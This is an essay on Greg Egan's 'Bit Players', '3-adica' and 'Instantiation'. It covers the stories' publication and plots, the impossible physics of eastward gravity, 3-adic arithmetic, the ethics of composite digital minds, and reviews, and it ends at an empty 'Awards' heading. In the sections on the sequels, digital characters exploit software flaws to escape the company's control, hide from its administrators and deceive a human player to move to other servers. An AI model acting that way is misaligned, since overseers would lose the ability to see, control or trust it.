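# Greg Egan's "Bit Players": a game character who works out that her world is simulated

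## The story, its plot and its two sequels

"Bit Players" is a 2014 science fiction story by the Australian writer Greg Egan. Its main character, Sagreda, wakes in a world where gravity pulls sideways, doubts the explanation she is given for it, and learns that she is a background figure in a video game. Egan later wrote two sequels, "3-adica" (2018) and "Instantiation" (2019), in which she looks for a way out.

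Egan published his first story in 1983. He made his name in the early 1990s with hard science fiction, which builds its plots on real science and mathematics, and has won Hugo and Locus awards, according to Tor.com's author biography, *Greg Egan*. He later published nothing for several years while he advocated for refugees arriving in Australia, and SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* dates his return to fiction to 2007.

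A non-player character is a figure in a game, such as a shopkeeper or a guard, who is run by the software rather than by a player. Most of those in Egan's games have no inner life, but a few do. In *Asimov's — March/April 2019*, a review of the third story, Silverwolf sorts the inhabitants of Egan's virtual worlds into humans who enter through virtual reality devices, computer-generated characters without consciousness, and self-aware beings created as adjuncts to the games. The humans pay to be there, so the characters call them customers. The self-aware beings, assembled from the brain scans of people long dead, are the bit players. The title works as a pun, since a bit player is an actor with a very small part and a bit is the smallest unit of computer data.

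### Publication

"Bit Players" first appeared in the Winter 2014 issue of the web magazine *Subterranean Online*. The *Subterranean Online* entry in AustLit, a database of Australian writing, lists Jonathan Strahan as guest editor. Readers were discussing the story by 6 January 2014 in the MetaFilter thread *Why is Everything Tilted?* Egan also lists it on his website among the stories he has put online himself.

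The sequels came out in print, in *Asimov's Science Fiction*. "3-adica" ran in the September/October 2018 issue, and Author Wars' *3-adica*, a publication record, also has it in an anthology of the year's hard science fiction. "Instantiation" followed in March/April 2019, by the companion record, Author Wars' *Instantiation*. All three then went into *The Best of Greg Egan*, a 731-page hardcover from Subterranean Press, and into a collection that Egan published himself in January 2020. He named the collection *Instantiation*, after the last of the three. (Booksellers disagree by a day about the release: Apple Books' *Instantiation* has 24 January, Goodreads the 23rd.)

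"Bit Players" is the first of the three Sagreda stories, both in her life and in order of publication. In the collection, whose contents Egan lists in *Latest books*, it is the seventh of eleven stories, "3-adica" is the ninth and "Instantiation" is the eleventh. The two stories in between have nothing to do with Sagreda. "Break My Fall" is about a journey to Mars, and "The Slipway" is about strange new stars in the sky.

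Readers could miss the connection between the three stories. Horton (2019), in *Rich Horton Reviews Short Fiction*, introduced "Instantiation" as a sequel to "3-adica" without mentioning "Bit Players" (2014). In a Goodreads review of the collection *Instantiation*, Pavel Lishin says he hadn't realised the first two stories shared a universe until he found them in the same book. Another reviewer there, Antti Värtö, treated the three as a single novella in parts. That fairly describes how they read in sequence, though Egan wrote them over several years and each had to stand alone in a magazine. AustLit classes "Bit Players" as a short story, while both sequels are novellas.

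### "Bit Players"

A woman wakes with no memory of her past. The central event in her world's official history is the Calamity, which changed the way gravity works. Before it, things fell towards the centre of the planet. Now they fall sideways, according to the summary in AustLit's *Bit Players*, and Oleksandr Zholud, another reviewer of *Instantiation*, specifies that they fall east. On such a planet, ground that was once level would be a cliff face.

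Sagreda has no past of her own to compare with this history, so she begins to question the explanation itself and what the Calamity could have been. A pull that always points east is implausible as a law of nature, because an object that fell all the way around the planet would return to its starting point moving faster than before, with no source for the extra energy. Rothman, in *Subterranean Online, Winter 2014*, describes the first part of the story as her gradually figuring out what she is.

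Another character, Gerther, confirms this in a scene that Egan chose to advertise the story in *Miscellaneous Fiction*. Gerther tells Sagreda that they are both part of the scenery in a game world. Their job is to behave as if they had lived there all their lives and to take "the gimmick" seriously. She doesn't think much of the gimmick: "Any bright ten-year-old could see through this world in five minutes". But a character who lets a customer see that she knows it is a farce gets deleted.

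Egan put that exchange on his website, which gave away the discovery before a reader had opened the story. He presumably didn't think the surprise mattered much. The premise has been familiar for decades, and Sagreda isn't unusual in seeing through her world. A MetaFilter reader, topynate, noticed that all the bit players work out the trick very quickly. In the scene, Sagreda learns a rule she hadn't worked out herself and now has to live under: a character is punished for *showing* a customer that she knows. Knowing is safe enough, and so, evidently, is talking about it when no customer is around, since Gerther does so.

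The game's world is shoddy because it is adapted from what MetaFilter readers quote as an "obscure pulp novel called East", by William Tush. Yev, reviewing *Instantiation*, mentions a device that converts books into virtual reality worlds. SludgeNet, the company that runs the games, has in effect made other people live in a world based on a novelist's careless idea about gravity. Sagreda has no lost natural order to recover and no Calamity to reverse, because the catastrophe is only back story.

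The job requires her to take all this on trust, and she is badly suited to it. Yev joked that the developers expected a non-player character and got someone who "only cared about doing experimental isekai physics" (isekai is the Japanese genre in which a person wakes up in another world). She is still curious after the revelation, but now she has to hide her curiosity from the customers.

Egan leaves Sagreda's future unsettled at the end of the story. On MetaFilter, a reader called Nelson complained of an abrupt "half-conclusion", while mountmccabe liked being left to imagine what happens next. Egan continued the story four years later, with Sagreda still inside the games.

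### "3-adica"

By the start of the second story, Sagreda and her lover, Mathis, have learned how to travel from game to game. Egan (2018) explains in *Inside "3-adica"* that they are still trapped in the network as a whole, playing roles that none of the customers want. Customers pay to be the hero or the monster, so the bit players have to fill the other roles.

Sagreda and Mathis are trying to reach 3-adica, a legendary game whose space follows an unusual arithmetic in which a number gets smaller as higher powers of 3 divide it. The company wrote its software for more ordinary games, and the pair hope that rules this strange will make it fail in ways that let them escape. In "Bit Players", bad physics let Sagreda recognise the game for what it was, and now she is looking for odd mathematics that might break one.

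Most of the difficulty is in getting there. The story begins one step short of the goal, in a pastiche of Victorian London ruled by a vampire elite. Yev lists its sources as Doyle, Dickens, Stoker, Stevenson and Shelley, so this world too comes from other people's books. Hallett, in *Asimov's — September/October 2018*, says the two find themselves cast as strange characters in it and calls their journey a passage through parallel universes. That term overstates what Egan describes, which is a set of games on one network.

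According to Soh, in *Soh Kam Yung reviewed Instantiation by Greg Egan*, they have to survive in London while they gather the materials for the final jump. The jump depends on a flaw in the graphics processor, the part of the computer that draws the scene. By Yev's account, the exploit involves colour values, produces visual glitches and will carry them into the next game. In the first story Sagreda worked out that her world was fake by reasoning about gravity, but to move between worlds she needs to know something about the computer that runs them.

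The plan works, at least for a time. When the third story begins, the characters are living unnoticed among the game worlds in a place they made for themselves.

### "Instantiation"

They have escaped SludgeNet's control but still depend on its computers. The company is losing money and may shut down, and Worlds Without End's synopsis of *Instantiation* describes the fugitives as "utterly dependent on its hardware resources". Hiding has protected them since Gerther's warning, but if the company fails and its machines are switched off, everyone in the refuge will cease to exist, even if nobody outside has discovered them.

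So they need another platform to run on, and they can't get to it without someone on the outside. In Silverwolf's summary, the central action is Sagreda's return to a game, where the others' survival depends on her manipulating a living human being. This is much riskier than performing in front of customers, as she did in "Bit Players", because she has to get someone who could notice her to do something for her.

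In the game, the mathematical philosophers of the 1930s fight Nazis. The scheme involves impersonating Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The human players, mindless simulations and conscious characters around Sagreda all take part in the same technical conversations.

Janelle, another reviewer of *Instantiation*, sums up the three stories as the characters' "progress to autonomy". Horton found the platform Sagreda is trying to reach even more intriguing than the part about Gödel, and he was careful not to reveal what it is.

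## How the characters reason from the rules of their worlds

According to the official history of Sagreda's world, the Calamity made things fall east instead of down. She has no memories to check this against, but she can still ask whether it makes sense. Letson (2019), in *Russell Letson Reviews The Best of Greg Egan by Greg Egan*, writes that the world is so "sloppily worked out" that she "intuitively knows" its physics can't be consistent. Rothman describes her as figuring it out slowly. Both can be right, since she could sense that something was wrong before she worked out what it was.

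School physics is enough to show what is wrong with the premise. The calculations below apply it to a planet the size of Earth and don't reproduce Sagreda's own argument.

### A world tipped on its side

Over a short distance, an eastward pull works just like ordinary gravity. If a field-sized patch of ground is pictured turned through ninety degrees, it becomes a cliff face, with east at the bottom, west at the top and the sky out in front. A stone dropped from a ledge speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second, as it would on Earth. A pendulum hangs towards the east, and water collects in any hollow that has rock on its eastern side. People living on the ledges could build and climb by the usual rules. They could not use any experiment inside a closed room to find out whether gravity had changed direction or somebody had tipped the room over.

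The direction of east changes slightly as one travels, because the planet is round. Along the equator it turns by about a hundredth of a degree in a kilometre and nearly a degree in a hundred kilometres. Nobody would notice that from a ledge, so a game whose customers stay in one small region can treat east as a fixed direction.

### Once round the equator

The trouble comes from the planet as a whole. Physicists call a force conservative if it does no net work on an object that travels round a closed path. Ordinary gravity is conservative. A cart that rolls down a hill gains energy, and returning it to the top takes the same amount. A map can therefore give every place a height, and the energy that an object of a given weight gains in a fall depends only on the difference between the two heights.

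No consistent map of heights can be drawn for Sagreda's world. Every place has to be lower than the place just to the west of it, so the height drops by a kilometre for every kilometre travelled east. After a full circuit from any town, that town would have to be 40,000 kilometres below itself. M. C. Escher drew the same impossibility in his lithograph *Waterfall*, where water runs steadily down a channel and arrives at the top of the fall that feeds it.

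The size of the error is easy to work out. Put one kilogram on a frictionless track round the equator and let it go. The pull on it is 9.8 newtons and the track is about 40,000,000 metres long, so over one lap it gains

9.8 × 40,000,000 ≈ 3.9 × 10^8 joules.

That is over ninety times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. Setting the energy gained equal to the kinetic energy, ½mv², gives a speed of about 28 kilometres per second. The object reaches this speed after 48 minutes, as it passes its starting point, and gains the same energy again on each further lap. Its speed after *n* laps is 28 × √*n* kilometres per second, so it is about 40 after the second lap and 56 after the fourth. An endless belt round the equator would run a power station for ever without fuel.

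(The object needs the track. An eastward pull has no inward part, so a loose stone would leave the ground as the planet curved away beneath it. By the end of the first lap the track has to press inwards on the object with more than twelve times its normal weight.)

Forces of this kind do exist, and they don't break the laws of nature, because something supplies the energy. In a power station, a changing magnetic field drives electric charge around a closed loop of wire, and the energy comes from whatever turns the generator. A defender of the official history could suggest that the Calamity also tapped some store of energy, but the obvious candidate, the planet's spin, is too small a source. Earth's rotation holds only about 2 × 10^29 joules, while moving its oceans, which have a mass of about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms, around the planet once would take about 4 × 10^29 joules, even allowing for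 the shorter circuits at high latitudes.

A cleverer defence would make the pull inversely proportional to the distance from the planet's axis. If the pull is equally strong everywhere, even a small loop gives free energy in most places. North of the equator, for instance, a traveller can go east along one parallel and return west along a slightly shorter one further north, gaining more energy on the first leg than they lose on the second. With the adjusted pull, any loop that doesn't circle the axis gives no net energy, so Sagreda could spend years in a good laboratory without finding anything wrong. A full lap still yields 3.9 × 10^8 joules per kilogram, though, now at every latitude. The pull also grows without limit towards the poles, where east is undefined.

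She doesn't have to make the journey to know this. The rule and the shape of the planet are enough.

She doesn't need to wait for somebody to build a track, because the air would go round the planet first. In a normal atmosphere, the pressure rises towards the ground by just enough to hold up the air above. If east is down, the pressure would have to rise all the way round the planet and be higher on returning to its starting point than it was at the start, which is impossible. So nothing holds the air up, and it falls east. With no obstacles, it would pass the speed of sound in about 35 seconds. Drag against the ground would slow the wind, but only by turning its energy into heat, and the pull would keep supplying more. The sea would run east out of its basins, pile up against the next west-facing slope and spill over. Without the old inward pull, nothing would keep air or water on the planet.

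If the pull acted on rock as it acts on a loose stone, the whole planet would start to spin faster eastwards, and the stone wouldn't fall past it the way the history describes. So the Calamity must have changed gravity for stones, people and water but not for the cliff, and being able to stand on a ledge in a light breeze is already good evidence against the official account.

### From a false history to a made world

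This reasoning shows that a planet with an eastward pull all the way round can't exist, but it doesn't show that Sagreda is in a game. She can feel the pull, but she has to take the planet on trust, and the pull is possible without it. She might be on an ordinary cliff among people who are lying to her, or in a very large spacecraft under steady acceleration, where "down" is towards the engines. She might also be ill or dreaming. All of these explanations fit a stone that falls at the usual rate past a wall of rock, and none requires endless free energy.

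Some of the evidence suggests that Sagreda's world was made. A set built for visitors would make sense wherever they looked, but would stop making sense when somebody thought about the places they never went. Her world has just this flaw, although a dream might have it too.

Another clue is that she remembers no other world, yet has firm expectations about how things should fall. Letson attributes such knowledge to the "tacit understandings" that the game's makers copied from real people's brains. But she would find it hard to distinguish this from ordinary amnesia, in which a patient can forget her own name and still know that a dropped cup will break.

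She can't learn from physics who made the world or why. For that she depends on what Gerther tells her in the scene on Egan's website. Gerther's account of the world's purpose explains why nobody bothered to get the physics right. Gerther could be deluded or lying, but the account makes predictions that a story about a natural disaster doesn't. If it is true, some of the people passing through should behave like tourists, and characters who speak too freely in front of them should disappear.

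The characters get their best evidence that their world is software by acting on the theory. In Letson's summary, Sagreda and others form a community that "fiddles the game's rules" and eventually gets its members out into other games. If a person can get from a cliff to a London full of vampires by treating the world as software, it's hard for her to go on believing in the spacecraft. The objection that she dreamed the journey would count equally against anyone's evidence for anything.

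### Whether they see through it too quickly

Topynate, a MetaFilter reader, wondered why all the bit players catch on so fast. Topynate reasoned that either the trick is "blatantly obvious" or the contributors, the real people whose brain scans went into the characters, were good at this kind of puzzle. To explain why people with scanned brains might also be good at spotting a brain-in-a-vat scenario (a thought experiment in which a machine feeds false experiences to a disembodied brain), Topynate suggested that the characters "were slapped together from cryonics patients", people frozen after death in the hope that later technology can revive them.

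It's a good joke and might even be a good guess, but the first explanation is simpler and fits Gerther's remark about a bright ten-year-old. The child wouldn't need to know about joules. Anyone who has seen a globe can work out that a ball that keeps falling east will come back to where it started.

Being new also helps Sagreda see the flaws in her world's story. Letson describes her as "newly generated", so she hasn't had a childhood in which adults told her to stop asking about the Calamity. People can live with an inconsistent story for a long time if everyone around them does the same. The bit players have to pretend they have always lived with the story, but each of them first met it as an adult with expectations from another world. The customers presumably notice the same flaws but don't care, because they came for a cliff world and can go home afterwards.

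The game removes characters who know the truth and show it, but spares those who sincerely believe in the Calamity. Over time it ought to fill up with believers and discreet sceptics, so this selection would not explain a lack of believers. If topynate is right that every bit player sees through the Calamity, then there were hardly any believers to begin with, which again suggests that the trick is obvious.

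The cryonics conjecture is more useful for explaining the second step, from "this history is false" to "this is a game". That step doesn't follow from the physics, and how quickly someone took it would depend on the ideas she already had. Someone who had arranged to be frozen would half expect to wake up somewhere strange, possibly inside a computer, whereas someone who had never heard of a simulated world might sooner suspect a god or a conspiracy, or doubt her own sanity. But a bit player contains material from many people, so most of them would have to be people who had arranged to be frozen, and nothing in Gerther's remark suggests that they were.

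Rothman had the opposite complaint, that the story reveals its concept "far too slowly". This complaint is about how long the reader has to wait, whereas topynate's was about how little time the characters need. Anyone who has read much science fiction will guess "simulation" within a page or two, and then has to sit through the reasoning of Sagreda, who doesn't know she is in a science fiction story. Having her guess sooner would have shortened the reader's wait but strengthened topynate's case.

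### Rules that might break the software

In "3-adica", Sagreda and Mathis hope to find a mismatch between the rules of the game they are trying to reach and the program that has to carry them out. Sagreda made her first discovery by finding a contradiction in a rule that looked simple, but this game's rules are consistent, even though they look absurd.

The rules come from a real branch of mathematics. In the 3-adic numbers, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work as usual, and only the size of a number changes. To find the 3-adic magnitude of a whole number, look for the highest power of 3 that divides it, and take 1 over that power. The number 18 is 2 × 9, so 9 is the highest power of 3 that goes into it, and its magnitude is 1/9. Egan writes this as |18| = 1/9. In the same way |3| = 1/3 and |9| = 1/9, while 1, 2, 10 and every other number that 3 doesn't divide have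 magnitude 1. For a fraction, divide the magnitude of the top by the magnitude of the bottom, which makes |1/3| equal to 3. (Zero has magnitude 0, as it does in ordinary arithmetic.)

The distance between two numbers is the magnitude of their difference. Take the points 0, 1 and 10:

- from 0 to 1 is |1| = 1
- from 0 to 10 is |10| = 1
- from 1 to 10 is |9| = 1/9

In this arithmetic, 1 and 10 are close together and equally far from 0, like the corners of a tall, thin triangle, whereas on an ordinary ruler the three points lie in a row, with 1 close to 0 and 10 far away. Every triangle here has at least two equal sides, and the third is never longer than those two. This is because any power of 3 that divides two numbers also divides their sum, so by this measure the sum is never larger than the larger of the two.

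Walking is strange too. Suppose a character sets out from 0 in steps of 1. She is at distance 1 after one step and still at distance 1 after two. The third step brings her to distance 1/3, the ninth to 1/9, and the 243rd to 1/243. However many steps she takes, she never gets further than 1 from her starting point.

Egan also shows how this affects written numbers. In ordinary decimals, digits matter less the further right they are, but when 3-adic numbers are written in base 3, digits matter less the further left they are, so a number can run on for ever to the left. An endless row of 1s ending in 2, …1112, is exactly one half. Cutting it off at 11112 gives 122 in ordinary notation. Twice 122 is 244, which is 243 + 1. Since |243| is only 1/243, 244 is very close to 1, and so 122 is very close to a half.

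This suggests one way the game could go wrong, although Egan's essay doesn't say which part of the software would fail. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so when a number is too long it keeps the digits on the left and rounds off the ones on the right. This works well for ordinary distances, but the digits on the right matter most for 3-adic distances, so two points that should be almost touching could end up as far apart as whole numbers can be.

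Square roots are another likely weak spot. Game software routinely uses them to measure distances. For example, the diagonal of a square with sides of 1 is the square root of 2, but Egan proves that 2 has no square root in the 3-adic numbers. The square of any whole number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so subtracting 2 from it never gives a multiple of 3. This means that no square is closer to 2 than a 3-adic distance of 1. But 7 does have a 3-adic square root. One approximation is 175, whose square, 30,625, is at a 3-adic distance of only 1/2187 from 7. If a programmer copied an ordinary distance routine into such a world, it would sometimes give a sensible answer and sometimes need a square root that doesn't exist.

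The sources differ a little on what the pair want. Egan has them looking for cracks so that they can "slip through them into freedom". Soh, in *A collection of fascinating Hard SF stories by Australian writer Greg Egan*, describes a place to live where the system administrators can't observe them. The synopsis on Worlds Without End likewise describes an escape to a safe place that is "only rumored to exist". These goals may be the same, because software that can't interpret a world probably can't monitor it very well either.

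The plan is a gamble, unlike Sagreda's first discovery, because thinking about gravity couldn't affect the world she was in. She and Mathis are running on the system they hope to overload, and it may stop entirely if it fails badly enough. They need it to fail just enough that it stops controlling them but keeps running them. The plan seems to work, since Letson admits that he still can't quite follow the number theory but reports that the bit players can, "to their eventual benefit".

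## How the characters are made, used and deleted

The game's makers built Sagreda from the brain scans of many real people, the contributors, and her sense of how a stone ought to fall comes from them. Worlds Without End calls characters of this sort "sentient composites".

### From brain scans to a character

Letson gives the clearest account of how the characters are made. The makers copy pieces from many scanned brains and remove whatever would show whose brain a piece came from, leaving memories and habits of understanding that belong to no particular person. Together, the pieces have become a coherent individual who is aware of herself.

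Something like this would happen if the makers kept only what the contributors had in common. A thousand English speakers agree about what a cup is and what happens when one falls off a table, but each remembers a different kitchen. If their scans were combined, the shared knowledge would grow stronger and the memories of particular kitchens would fade. Psychologists call general knowledge semantic memory and the memory of particular events episodic memory. A new composite has plenty of semantic memory, along with language and practical skills, but no episodic memory of her own.

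Removing the biographies protects the contributors' privacy. It also leaves Sagreda, who is a composite of them, without a past, so nobody outside is looking for her or could recognise her. If the company had copied one dead woman whole, her sister might have recognised her in a game and hired a lawyer.

The terms on which the contributors gave their scans matter less to her than one might expect. The contributors are long dead by the time of the story, and they could only have consented for themselves. A woman can agree to let a company use her memories, but she can't commit the person it later creates, by mixing those memories with other people's, to a life of unpaid work.

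(One reviewer saw the composites differently. Hallett takes them for human beings who have immersed themselves in simulations, which would make the whole complaint much weaker, since a human visitor can presumably leave. Egan calls Sagreda and Mathis "digital beings".)

### The job

Gerther, who explains the game to Sagreda, calls what they do a job. The nearest real job is acting. An actor also pretends to have lived all her life in a place she hasn't, and a theatre might well sack her for telling the audience that the set is fake. But she auditioned for the part, the theatre pays her, she goes home at night, and she would survive being sacked. Sagreda never applied for her role, and Gerther says nothing about wages. The game is Sagreda's only home, and the company will delete her if she tells a customer what she knows.

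The characters also get poor parts, because they play only the roles that customers have turned down. In a London run by vampires, those roles presumably include the vampires' prey. Egan calls the games "exploitative".

Wages are relevant to someone who lives in a computer because customers pay for a world with people in it, and she is one of those people. She also needs computer time to exist, and that time costs money.

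It's less obvious why the company uses conscious characters at all, since the games also contain mindless ones who could fill the background just as well. The mindless ones probably fall short when a customer talks to them. He can ask a shopkeeper about her children, her prices or the Calamity, and no writer can prepare an answer to everything. A composite can make one up because she has a human being's general knowledge. For a company that Letson calls "bargain-basement", copying that knowledge from old scans might well be cheaper than paying writers. On this reading, SludgeNet wanted good conversation, and the characters' consciousness was a side effect. Letson's account also suggests this, since he says the characters became self-aware "despite the limits" of the software they run on.

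A real firm would have good reason not to make characters from brain scans. A character who understands enough to improvise about her world may also understand enough to see that it's absurd, and then the firm has to police her. In 2014, copying people was a reasonable guess at how a game might produce fluent conversation, but language models have since learned it from written text, which is cheaper. Egan's company makes most sense if it already had a stock of brain scans available and didn't think very hard about what it was building.

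### What the deletion rule hides

The company may see the rule as ordinary quality control. Customers pay to enjoy the world, and a villager who calls it a farce spoils their enjoyment. A manager could have such villagers removed as faulty products without wondering whether they have feelings. Whatever the motive, the rule keeps customers from finding out what the villagers are.

A customer can judge whether a character has a mind only by what she does. Programmers can make mindless characters weep and beg too, so when Sagreda screams, he can put it down to good design. He would find it much harder to explain a villager who takes him aside, says she knows he is a customer and asks what year it is outside, but the company deletes characters who do that.

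If the other characters were free to speak, their silence would be evidence that they aren't conscious. Suppose a customer spends an evening among twenty villagers, each of whom, if conscious and unafraid, would have an independent one-in-ten chance of confiding in him. The chance that all twenty would keep quiet is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. Mindless villagers with no such line in their script would always keep quiet, so after a silent evening he should cut the odds that the villagers are conscious to about an eighth of what they were. But under the deletion rule, frightened villagers keep quiet as reliably as mindless ones, so he can't learn anything from their silence. A customer who has never heard of the rule will still take it as a sign that none of them is conscious.

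One confession probably wouldn't convince him anyway. Writers have long had characters remark that they are in a story, so he might laugh and walk on. To persuade him, a character would need weeks of conversation, with time for him to go away and come back with better questions, and she won't get that if the company deletes her after the first evening.

SludgeNet's staff are in a better position to know whether the characters are conscious. Soh mentions system administrators who can observe the characters, and Gerther speaks plainly when no customer is near. If the administrators keep records, the best evidence that the characters are conscious is on the company's machines, and the only people who can read it would lose money by acting on it.

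### Whether there is anybody to wrong

In these stories, Egan mostly assumes that the characters are conscious rather than arguing for it. He tells the reader what Sagreda thinks, and a reader who has shared her puzzlement is unlikely to ask whether she really has any, but the customers can't see her thoughts.

The best argument that she has a mind is based on where she came from. Letson picks out a phrase from Egan's afterword to *The Best of Greg Egan*, "the materiality of the self". If a mind is something that matter does when it's arranged as a brain, then a computer that reproduces enough of that arrangement should have a mind too. The argument is strong for a complete copy of one brain but weaker for a patchwork, because consciousness might depend on connections that the makers cut when they took the pieces out. It won't persuade anyone who thinks that only living tissue can feel.

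Even if she were allowed to say she was conscious, that wouldn't settle whether she was. She got the word "conscious" from contributors who used it of themselves, so a sceptic would expect her to use it whether or not she felt anything. Egan dealt with a similar problem in his 1994 novel *Permutation City*, in which Paul Durham runs a computer copy of himself with its moments calculated out of order, to see whether the copy notices. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions about the book, Egan concedes that such experiments "prove nothing". The copy would end up in the same mental state either way, and so would give the same report.

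The deletion rule suppresses evidence that the characters have feelings. That evidence would fall short of proof, but suppressing it is still serious, because people never have proof of one another's feelings either. They infer them from similar behaviour and similar brains. Sagreda behaves like a person, and the part of her that isn't software design came from human brains.

If she is conscious, any moral claims she has are her own, not the contributors'. Deleting her leaves the scans intact for the company to reuse, so the contributors lose nothing. If deletion wrongs anybody, it wrongs her. The company couldn't make amends by building a second composite from the same scans, because the new character would have general knowledge, such as what a cup is, but wouldn't know Gerther.

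A character made entirely from what other people left behind may still have claims of its own. Children get their genes from two people and their words from hundreds, and nobody thinks this gives their parents and teachers the right to kill them.

Adam, in Egan's "Uncanny Valley", is a recording of one dead man, a celebrity writer, in a robot body that looks just like him. Letson links Adam to the bit players through the Loadstone corporation, which the stories mention. Adam has gaps in his memory, an unsettled legal status and doubts about whether his life can ever be his own. Sagreda has no original to live up to, so it's easier to see her as a separate person. But Adam has a famous face, and people outside have reason to care what becomes of him.

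### "Crystal Nights" and the gift of life

SludgeNet could say that Sagreda owes it her existence. Egan had already given that defence to a billionaire, Daniel Cliff, in *Crystal Nights* (2008). Cliff owns an extremely fast processor and hopes to use it to evolve conscious minds inside a simulated world. He tries to hire an AI researcher, Julie Dehghani, who tells him that evolution works by failure and death. When he offers to minimise the suffering, she asks what right they have to inflict any.

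Daniel answers that she is surely grateful to exist, whatever her ancestors went through. Julie agrees, but says that nobody inflicted their suffering on purpose and that humans could not have come about in any other way. Daniel then warns that someone with worse intentions will do it if he doesn't. She asks how his project would stop them, and goes home. He loses a good researcher, but her refusal changes nothing else because he has more names on his list.

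Daniel's creatures, the Phites, start out crab-like. He keeps a few thousand promising ones and has ten million others erased in an instant. Later he starves whole populations to force them to become cleverer, and tells himself that their hunger is shallow, like a hand jerking back from a flame. When they begin to talk, he uses software to translate their conversations and sort them by topic. He finds that the only entry under G is grief, and he orders an end to death.

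So evidence can persuade even Daniel up to a point, though he stops the Phites having children, to save room, and goes on controlling what they think. He got the evidence by listening to them talk among themselves, which SludgeNet's customers can't do. The evidence has less effect when it reaches the public. After a leak, protesters gather outside his tower with placards reading "Software Is Not Your Slave!", and he walks past them. He has broken no law and sells nothing they could boycott. SludgeNet depends on ticket sales, so it has more to fear from what its customers might learn.

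When Daniel reveals himself to Primo, one of the Phites, he asks for help with a war he expects in his own world. "I gave you life," he says. "How can you refuse me?" Primo has already pointed out that the Phites' lives would have been less hard if Daniel had waited for a better computer. This objection applies even more strongly to SludgeNet. Daniel can claim that the famines helped the Phites develop minds, but SludgeNet's mistreatment of Sagreda begins after it has made her, so it could have made the same woman and left her in peace.

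Egan's own view is close to Julie's. In *The Dust Theory*, which he posted in March 2007, a year before "Crystal Nights" appeared, he says his greatest regret about *Permutation City* is that he let his characters evolve intelligent life in a simulation without questioning it. Anyone who really did this, he writes, would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would have to struggle and die along the way. He argues that we have no right to do this to anyone else just because it happened to our own ancestors. He adds that an AI created by breeding and killing sentient programs "would have every right to despise its creators".

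This objection doesn't apply directly to the bit players. Their abilities came from human brains, which had already evolved, so nobody had to starve a planet of crabs to create Sagreda. The makers may have produced some failed composites first, though, and those incoherent minds could have suffered. "Bit Players" shifts the question from how minds are made to how their makers treat them afterwards. In the MetaFilter thread, a reader called mountmccabe thought the story took up issues that Egan had left unexplored in his more far-reaching work. Egan's regret about *Permutation City* suggests that mountmccabe was right.

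"Bit Players" also has a more believable villain than "Crystal Nights". Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a review from the journal of the British Science Fiction Association, doubted that people as unstable as those in "Crystal Nights" really run billion-dollar software companies. SludgeNet, a games company, doesn't need anyone unstable to do harm. It could delete Sagreda without any employee having to think about her, whereas Daniel in "Crystal Nights" at least had a nightmare about the world he was running.

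### The law and the machines

Letson reads the three stories as partly about the legal personhood of artificial minds, but the characters' way out is entirely technical. Horton describes them in "3-adica" as hacking the operating systems of the machines they run on, but the machines still belong to the company. By "Instantiation" they can run their own lives inside the network but still can't pay for the electricity it uses.

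If SludgeNet fails and closes, staying quiet in front of customers won't save the bit players, and they could die without anyone deciding to kill them. Unlike a tenant whose landlord goes bankrupt, they have no bodies to take elsewhere. They exist only as data on SludgeNet's machines, and a liquidator would have no obvious reason to look for people in a failed company's files.

The characters have no legal standing, so they can't ask a court to keep the power on while they move and have to smuggle themselves out. In Soh's summary of "Instantiation", they plan to lure back a player whose gaming system has a known flaw and use the flaw to reach other servers. Then they realise that the player may be keeping a log of the data they move, so they have to deceive the player and hide where they have gone. This is probably wise, because anyone who found them on a strange server might take them for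 a virus.

The characters now have their own reasons to hide the evidence that SludgeNet's rule used to hide. Telling the player the truth might have won them a witness, or even an ally with a lawyer, but everyone's life would have depended on one stranger's reaction. They choose secrecy, and if it works, people outside the game learn nothing that would help the next composite that someone builds.

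The Phites in "Crystal Nights" also depend on hardware that belongs to their owner, Daniel. They work out enough physics to make a small universe of their own and pull his crystals into it, leaving him in hospital with burns to sixty per cent of his body. Sagreda and her friends have no way to move the hardware they run on. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Best of Greg Egan* describes them as making their way to "independent existence". Moving to an ordinary server wouldn't give them that, because its owner could switch them off just as SludgeNet can.

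## What reviewers and readers made of it

Reviewers who read all three stories together took the bit players' struggle for independence seriously, but "Bit Players" had a mixed reception when it first came out alone. Rothman, reviewing the Winter 2014 issue of *Subterranean Online* for the review site Tangent Online, called it "a total misfire". He complained about the slow reveal and thought the concept too slight. He saw possibilities in a story about background characters, but felt that Egan did little with the idea after the reveal.

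The story is also missing from Tangent Online's *2014 Recommended Reading List*, which has 493 entries. The list includes six of the issue's eight stories, among them one by Bruce Sterling that Rothman had found far too long. But Rothman's are the only initials beside all six, so the omission mostly reflects his opinion again. The site's twenty reviewers could recommend anything they had read that year, and none of the others chose "Bit Players" either, though they may not have read it.

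### What readers argued about

The readers who discussed the story on MetaFilter that January were kinder, on the whole. One of them, aubilenon, called it "Totally Egan!" and wrote that, as usual with him, "the only character with any real personality is the Universe". Aubilenon meant this as praise, finding the universe interesting and troubling enough to carry the story. The compliment is odd for this story, since its universe is a shoddy fake and the interest lies in somebody noticing. Another reader, notbuddha, liked the story and was reminded of Vernor Vinge's "The Cookie Monster", in which office workers discover that they are simulations.

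Nelson liked the premise "well enough" but was underwhelmed by the writing. Nelson called the first section "incredibly tedious world explaining" and found the rest more interesting but uneven. Rothman also found the opening a chore, but thought the story had nowhere to go after the revelation, whereas Nelson thought it ended abruptly and too soon.

The exposition in the opening is partly defensible. Sagreda can't find the flaw in the official history until somebody has told her that history, and a reader who wants to spot the flaw before she does needs the same information. But the flaw is so easy to see that an adult reader doesn't need a long briefing.

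The sequels address the complaint about the ending fairly well by showing what became of Sagreda. They address Rothman's criticism even better than Nelson's, because nearly everything in them is about what the characters do once they know their world is simulated. But readers in 2014 had to wait four years for a sequel, and "3-adica" begins after Sagreda and Mathis have learned to travel, so it doesn't continue from where the first story breaks off. The sequels also can't remedy the length of the first story's opening.

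Mountmccabe enjoyed being left to imagine what happened next, and Egan left less room for that when he continued the story. But Mountmccabe had also partly wanted a whole novel, hesitating only because the game seemed "too obnoxious (on purpose)" to spend more time in. Egan's continuation suits this reader surprisingly well, since it keeps the characters but moves them to a different setting.

### Awards

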